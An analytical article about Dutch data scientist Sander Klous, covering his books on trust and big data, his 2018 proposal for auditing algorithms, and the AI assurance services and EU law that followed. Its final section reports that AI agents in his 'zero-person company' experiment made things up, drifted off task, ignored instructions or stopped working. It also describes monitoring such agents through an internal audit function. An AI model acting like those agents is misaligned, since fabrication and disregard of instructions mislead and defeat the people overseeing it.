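Klous and Wielaard had come to doubt that more openness would solve the problem. They distinguished blind trust from informed trust. People drink milk without investigating how the dairy produced it, while an investor studies a company before buying its shares. After the financial crisis, banks tried to regain the public's confidence by providing more information. Wielaard argued that this failed because ordinary customers want to trust their bank blindly. He also claimed, without giving evidence, that more information makes people more suspicious.

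This is hard to reconcile with the first book, which treated transparency as a weapon for citizens. Both views can hold if experts use the information and the public relies on their judgement, just as most people trust milk without checking it because somebody else inspects it.

### Traffic lights and roundabouts

Klous and Wielaard wanted to organise complicated systems in a modular, agile and decentralised (MAD) way, following three principles borrowed from software development. Modular means dividing a problem into parts, agile means developing a solution in small steps, and decentralised means sharing responsibility among several parties. Their two main examples were traffic and energy.

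In the slides *Trusted Analytics*, Klous distinguished two types of data ecosystem (the network of companies, users and systems that exchange data), which he called traffic lights and roundabouts. The slides do not define these terms, but their meaning can probably be inferred from how the two junctions work. At a traffic light, a central system decides who may go. Drivers obey without knowing how it works, and if it fails, the junction stops working properly. No one controls a roundabout as a whole. Drivers can see what the others are doing and decide for themselves, as long as they give way to traffic already on it.

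Klous gave Google's fact checker as an example of moving from traffic lights to roundabouts. Suppose a false claim about a vaccine is spreading online. In a traffic-light system, Google would decide that the claim was false and hide it, and users would have to trust Google's judgement. With the fact checker, outside organisations investigate the claim and publish their verdicts, and Google shows a verdict next to the search result with the organisation's name. Readers can look at the evidence, compare it with other sources and decide for themselves.

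The judgement is now decentralised, but Google still decides which organisations qualify and when their verdicts appear, and it can withdraw the feature. Many readers will also look only at the verdict, which is again blind trust, this time in the fact-checkers. Real roundabouts have a comparable weakness, since a heavy stream of cars from one direction can keep everyone else waiting.

The book does address this problem. One chapter covers the dark side of platforms, including winner-takes-all markets. The next, under the heading "Appstore meets Wikipedia", proposes a platform that separates the companies supplying services from the parties managing it. If Google managed the search results but somebody else set the rules for fact-checkers, its system would be closer to a real roundabout.

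For oversight, Klous and Wielaard proposed the "million eyes" principle, under which a large group of people checks the work instead of a central authority, as on Wikipedia. Wielaard also mentioned Civicscape, which made software for predicting crime. Critics said its algorithm discriminated, so the company published it for anyone to inspect, explaining that "Many eyes make our tools better for all". But outsiders may be unable to check a crime prediction the way a reader can check a date on Wikipedia, because errors may show only in police data they do not have. Publishing the code also does not guarantee that anyone competent will examine it.

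Wielaard suggested that accountants could organise the checking, with help from technical specialists. He put this to Rachel Botsman, an Australian writer who had just published her own book on trust. She agreed that trust was moving from institutions to networks of people, but saw no role for accountants in judging the ethics and intentions of algorithms because, in her view, they belonged to the institutions that people had stopped trusting. Wielaard answered that accountants would direct a network of checkers, not replace it. This could work if the public trusts the network more than it distrusts accountants. The profession also had an interest in finding new work. In his 2014 talk, Klous had shown a slide about jobs that computers might take over, which gave a figure of 95 per cent for accountants.

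### Reception

Most of the evidence for the books' success comes from Klous's own biographies. According to *Prof. dr. S. Klous* in Compact, a magazine published by KPMG, the first book was runner-up for Dutch management book of the year in 2015. The second topped the management book charts when it came out, and the Dutch order of organisation advisers, the Ooa, nominated it for its own prize. In a later year, the Ooa prize jury chose ten nominees from a longlist of more than 90, according to Boom Management's *Welk boek wordt Ooa boek van het jaar* ("Which book will be Ooa book of the year").

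Rob Heinsbroek reviewed both books for *Accountant*, a Dutch magazine for the profession. Heinsbroek (2015), in *Bronnen* ("Sources"), found the first readable, with many practical examples, and suitable for beginners. He complained that Klous and Wielaard mentioned objections to big data but quickly reasoned them away by saying that people must learn to handle it well. The criticism is fair, because in their preview Klous and Wielaard called people's fears understandable and then replied that resistance offers no solutions, without telling worried readers which uses of data to refuse.

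In *Accountant* (2018), he again found the second book accessible but too optimistic. Klous and Wielaard discussed the drawbacks of letting organisations manage themselves, he wrote, but left the impression that everything would be fine as long as people did it the MAD way. He also made fun of their buzzwords, remarking that the world they described as "VUCA" (volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous) had always been like that. These reviews are friendly but critical, though they come from a single reviewer, in a magazine that had printed Wielaard's article about the second book two issues earlier.

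### Speaker, teacher and board member

Klous was speaking and writing about big data before the first book. An early profile, TIAS's *Dr. Sander Klous*, says that he often gave keynote speeches at major events and regularly published in well-known newspapers and magazines, but it doesn't name any of them. The articles listed by Compact are easier to confirm, and run from a piece on creative destruction in October 2013 to "In algorithms we trust" in September 2018. In one from December 2015, set in 2045, Klous and Wielaard meet in a café in a "Natural Zone".

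In 2015 Klous taught in TIAS's master class on digital and social strategy. He advised companies to experiment with new trends without putting the whole business at risk. In an interview with the school, he also described a lecture to marketing staff at a large insurer, who realised that their data revealed a lot about the labour market. A rise in overwork in an industry, for example, might mean that jobs there were disappearing. The staff concluded that they understood such an industry better than an employment agency did, and Klous saw possibilities for new kinds of business. He did not mention that customers had supplied the data to get insurance, or that this sort of reuse makes many people uneasy about big data.

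He has since joined Privacy First, a Dutch organisation that defends privacy, as a general board member. According to its *New board members*, he works on the responsible use of data at both KPMG and the university, mainly from a risk management perspective.

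## The 2018 proposal to audit algorithms, and what came of it

Around 2017, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* asked scientists how to improve the internet. Klous suggested a certificate to guarantee the privacy, safety and ethics of learning systems, according to Amsterdam Data Science's English summary, *Sander Klous Features in ‘De Volkskrant’ on Responsible Data Science & Internet*. He argued that consumers rely on safety marks for other products and need something similar for big-data applications, because most are black boxes. People cannot easily find out for themselves, he said, whether an app that selects job applicants discriminates against women or minorities, whether a hospital's software makes the right diagnosis, or whether the apps on their phones protect their privacy.

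Such a certificate would be hard to justify. A laboratory can test one toaster and expect others of the same model to behave the same way, but a learning system may change after the test, and there was no agreed test for ethics. In September 2018, Klous and his KPMG colleague Frank van Praat made a more modest proposal in Compact. *In algorithms we trust* returned to a question from Klous's 2017 book, that of who checks algorithms. It proposed algorithm assurance, in which an auditor gives an opinion on how an organisation develops, uses and controls its algorithms.

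### The argument from history

The financial audit grew out of public distrust of companies' annual reports more than a century ago. Klous and Van Praat saw the same distrust developing toward algorithms, which now influence credit scores, prison sentences and medical diagnoses, often without any explanation of how they reach a result. They concluded that auditors should audit algorithms as they already did accounts. An organisation could then use the auditor's opinion to show the public that it had its algorithms under control.

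One of their examples was Sabre, a reservation system that let travel agents in the 1970s book flights on most airlines almost instantly. It could favour American Airlines, and the company's president, Robert Crandall, told a Senate hearing that this was the whole point of having it. Klous and Van Praat thought such an answer would be disastrous for a technology company today, because people now expect platforms to respect society's values. But those values are unclear and keep changing, and the law lags behind.

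Sabre also shows a weakness in the argument, since American regulators had to ban biased displays in 1984. Financial audits depend on compulsion too, because the law requires large companies to have them. In 2018 no comparable law required organisations to have their algorithms audited, and those with the worst algorithms had the least reason to volunteer.

### Deciding what matters

When auditors plan an audit, they set a threshold, called materiality, for what is important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the audit. They do not check every transaction, and the threshold determines how much they test. An investor needs more accurate figures than a job seeker preparing for an interview. Auditors therefore use professional judgement to set the threshold, taking into account the company's size, its position in society and the law.

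For algorithms, Klous and Van Praat wanted materiality to depend on how seriously a result can affect someone and how many people it reaches. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences needs much closer examination than one that recommends films on Netflix. A false story that misleads one person may do little harm, but Facebook's news feed influences how hundreds of millions of people see the world.

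This works for clear cases, but there is no common unit for comparing a wrongful month in prison with a million bad film recommendations. In accounts, every error has a value in money, so an auditor can add the errors up and compare the total with the company's profit.

An overall error rate can also hide which groups the errors affect. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 100 of 10,000 job applicants. An error rate of 1 per cent may seem immaterial, but if all 100 belong to a minority with only 200 applicants, the algorithm has wrongly rejected half of that group. Auditors would need thresholds for separate groups as well as an overall one. Klous and Van Praat expected the courts to decide, case by case, when an algorithm is good enough, which gives auditors little guidance in the meantime.

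### Three lines of defence

Large organisations commonly divide the control of risk into three lines of defence. One group runs the work and manages its risks, a second oversees those risks, and a third checks both. Klous and Van Praat applied the model to algorithms as follows:

- The first line consists of the data analysts and programmers who build and run the algorithms. They are responsible for good models, good code and reliable data.
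- The second line consists of specialists in risks such as security, privacy and ethics, who monitor whether the first line controls them.
- The third line consists of auditors, who form an opinion by testing the controls that the other two have set up.

The model saves work because auditors can rely on the second line, if it functions well, instead of building a parallel system of checks themselves.

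Klous and Van Praat thought linking the first two lines would be the hardest part. Developers organise their work by function, such as data management, architecture and testing, while risk specialists organise theirs by type of risk. A single risk can affect several functions. Privacy, for instance, affects which data the developers collect, where they store them and whether they may use real customers' records in a test. If each specialist adds a separate list of checks, the developers face overlapping demands and may treat them as paperwork.

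Their proposed solution came from finance, where firms had merged the requirements of different laws into one framework so that a single control could serve several purposes. They wanted to build such controls into developers' ordinary work. An extra layer of bureaucracy would do more damage here than in financial auditing, because algorithms change much faster than the yearly cycle of financial audits.

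### The navigation system

To explain what makes an algorithm trustworthy, Klous and Van Praat returned to Klous's example of the navigation system and the sponsoring petrol station. The map data must be valid, the system must calculate routes effectively and reliably in varying circumstances, and the results must serve the user's interests. They did not take the example through the three lines, but it could work like this:

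| Requirement | Developers | Risk specialists | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid data | Update the map and log every change | Set a time limit for adding road closures and follow up delays | Pick a sample of closures and check the log |
| Reliable calculation | Test each new version on trips at rush hour and during closures | Decide how large an error is acceptable and who may approve a release | Check that the tests took place and that nobody released a version that failed |
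| Results that serve the user | Compare recommended routes with the fastest ones, especially near sponsors | Forbid payments that influence routes and review sponsors' contracts | Compare the contracts with the rules and see whether anyone acted on suspicious results |

Suppose developers have one hour to add a road closure to the map and they take three. The log shows the delay, and the risk specialists ask for an explanation and a fix. Months later, the auditors find this closure in their sample and check whether anyone noticed the delay. They don't need to know how the software finds the shortest route. The log also records who changed the map, so the same control helps with security.

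The third requirement is harder to test because "best" can mean different things. The fastest route for each driver may send hundreds of cars past a school. The company would then be serving its users at the expense of people who never installed the app, and the app could still pass every check in the table. Somebody has to decide whether those people's interests count before an auditor can test this requirement.

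### Sound procedures and harmful results

Klous and Van Praat thought auditors could understand how an organisation monitors and controls advanced, self-learning algorithms, but did not expect them to follow the algorithms' logic. They compared this to seeing why a household appliance needs a circuit breaker without understanding its electronics. They wrote that auditors would not judge what happens "under the hood".

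But an organisation can follow sound procedures and still produce a harmful algorithm. A bank might document its data, test every version and get its privacy officer's approval, yet measure only the algorithm's average accuracy. The algorithm could then turn down reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood for years. A circuit breaker works because it measures the current and engineers know what level is dangerous. The comparison therefore supports measuring an algorithm's results at least as much as inspecting the procedures around it.

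Klous and Van Praat included ethics among the second line's subjects, so a good set of controls would test for discrimination. But an auditor who does not understand the algorithm can confirm that a test took place and still may not notice that it was the wrong one.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2022), which audits the Dutch government, examined nine algorithms, some simple and some complex. Three met all its basic requirements, including one that helped decide whether people were medically fit to drive and one that matched traffic fines to number plates. Six did not. The office responsible for identity data, which used one of the six, could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police, who used another, did not check for bias in their system for forecasting where crime was likely.

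Most of these were failures of control. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The identity office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. An audit of the kind Klous and Van Praat proposed could have found all of this, so the review partly supports them. It also shows the limits of checking controls, since finding that the police lacked a check does not establish whether their forecasts were biased.

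At least some algorithms can be inspected closely. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) reported that the government algorithms it audited could be analysed and were not black boxes. This is weaker evidence that large neural networks can be inspected, because their workings are much harder to follow.

Unlike a toaster cut off by a circuit breaker, an algorithm can be risky to switch off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, the Court of Audit found that this carried risks too, because staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

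### What to audit against

Financial auditors can check accounts against detailed accounting rules. Klous and Van Praat acknowledged that their profession lacked a model for algorithms, and wanted auditors to develop standards with programmers and data scientists. The Court of Audit had to write its own framework in 2021 because the government had none. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, the Dutch professional bodies for accountants and IT auditors were eager to begin but struggled for lack of methods.

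There are now standards for parts of the job. PwC, another of the four largest accounting firms, checks companies' controls over AI under general assurance standards from bodies such as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, according to PwC UK. These standards cover how to gather evidence and report on it for any subject. The international standard ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026) reports that PwC Canada now certifies companies against it. But a company with a good management system can still have a bad algorithm.

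Researchers have also proposed more specific methods. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applied one to New York City's law on bias audits. It warned that audits modelled on those of an established industry can still fall short in a new one, because they also need regulators, standard-setters and enforcement. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) found that auditors still needed clear instructions. It distinguishes process audits, which examine an organisation's governance, from technology-oriented audits, which examine what the AI system can do. The 2018 proposal was mainly for process audits.

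The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, issued guidance in October 2026 on how AI affects financial reporting and audits of financial statements, according to Umesh's *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (2026). Assessing these effects is a different task from judging whether a recruitment algorithm is fair.

### Who sells the opinion

KPMG stood to earn money from the audits that two of its employees recommended in its magazine. They were open about this opportunity, writing that standards would help auditors extend their impact beyond financial statements. By 2025 the four largest accounting firms were all pursuing it, and the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025) described the new audits as a source of revenue. KPMG also helps fund Klous's university research on auditing AI.

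A financial interest does not make the proposal wrong. Clients also pay for financial audits, and the profession has independence rules to limit the conflict. The risk grows when a firm also helps its clients prepare for the audit. KPMG offers to design and introduce controls for AI, and to assess whether a client is ready for an external audit. If it then performed the audit, it would be judging its own advice. Other firms face similar conflicts. Computable reports that Totta data lab, a data science firm, launched a quality mark for algorithms with a Dutch consultancy. Totta also develops algorithms, including some for detecting welfare fraud.

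An assurance firm also depends on its reputation, and KPMG Netherlands damaged its own. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB (2024), fined the firm 25 million dollars, the largest penalty the regulator had ever imposed. Between 2017 and 2022, hundreds of staff had shared answers to tests in mandatory training courses, including some on ethics and independence. The firm had also given the regulator false information about what it knew. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The regulator's announcement does not mention Klous, but the case illustrates the problem with relying on procedures, because a list of passed tests would not have shown that staff had shared the answers.

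KPMG (2025) replied in its annual report that it was changing its culture. It said that enhanced supervision had ended in September 2025 and that the regulator had acknowledged the firm's commitment to preventing such conduct.

### Services and law since 2025

KPMG Netherlands launched its AI Assurance service in the same month, seven years after the article. According to Bruins, PwC Netherlands announced a rival service, Assurance for AI, at almost the same time. PwC (2025) had already launched it in June, calling it the first of its kind. Deloitte expanded its own offering in August 2026 (Umesh, *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use*, 2026). Van Praat is now KPMG's partner for AI Assurance, while KPMG lists Klous as a partner for data and AI.

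KPMG offers assurance on how an organisation manages AI in general or on a single system. Its auditors first agree with the client what to examine, such as a system's performance or bias. They then choose criteria and tests, using KPMG's own Trusted AI Framework alongside ISO 42001 and the EU's AI Act, carry out the audit and report their findings. KPMG says this goes beyond a superficial process audit and can include whether a system's outcomes meet its objectives and the law. The service therefore goes further than the proposal in the 2018 article, under which auditors would not examine the workings of the algorithm. But KPMG helps choose the criteria it applies, so an outsider has to read them to know what a favourable opinion means.

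The AI Act could create more demand for algorithm audits. It sets requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems. These systems include recruitment software like the app in Klous's newspaper proposal. Like his version of materiality, the Act puts most of the burden on systems that can do serious harm.

These requirements are not yet in force. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argued that the EU had mostly just gained time.

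Even when the requirements apply, Article 43 of the Act will let providers of most of the listed systems carry out the required assessment themselves, so external audits will not become routine. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, is closer to the 2018 proposal because it requires the largest online platforms, including Facebook, to pay for an independent audit every year.

Dutch experience suggests that self-assessment has drawbacks. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) asked 70 government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems in current or past use. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. The Court also concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

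### Auditing AI agents

Klous has since turned to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves. In the "zero-person company" experiment, which he started with Wielaard, five agents took on roles such as chief executive and decided to open a web shop for personalised art, under a human supervisory board. According to KPMG (2025), agents in such broad roles tended to drift off task and make things up, and sometimes ignored their instructions or stopped working. The researchers replaced them with many disposable "micro-agents" for small steps, the approach Klous described in his inaugural lecture.

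This made the work easier to check. In *Zero Person Organizations*, his slides for a June talk, Klous (2026) proposed an internal audit department to monitor the agents, much like the third line of 2018. He also described the processes as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from step to step as work progresses. With an identification code for each run and snapshots along the way, an auditor can trace a mistake to the step that produced it. The language model behind each agent remains a black box, but its mistakes are less likely to go unnoticed.

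The slides compare agents' levels of autonomy to those of self-driving cars. An agent can do more alone in a simple, standardised, low-risk process, which is like a motorway, than in a complicated, risky one, which is like a city centre. At the fourth of five levels, agents work independently but refer problems to an oversight body. At the fifth, they govern themselves with minimal human input. No public statement by Klous on humans losing control of advanced AI turned up. His published concerns about agents mostly involve reliability, responsibility and trust in organisations.
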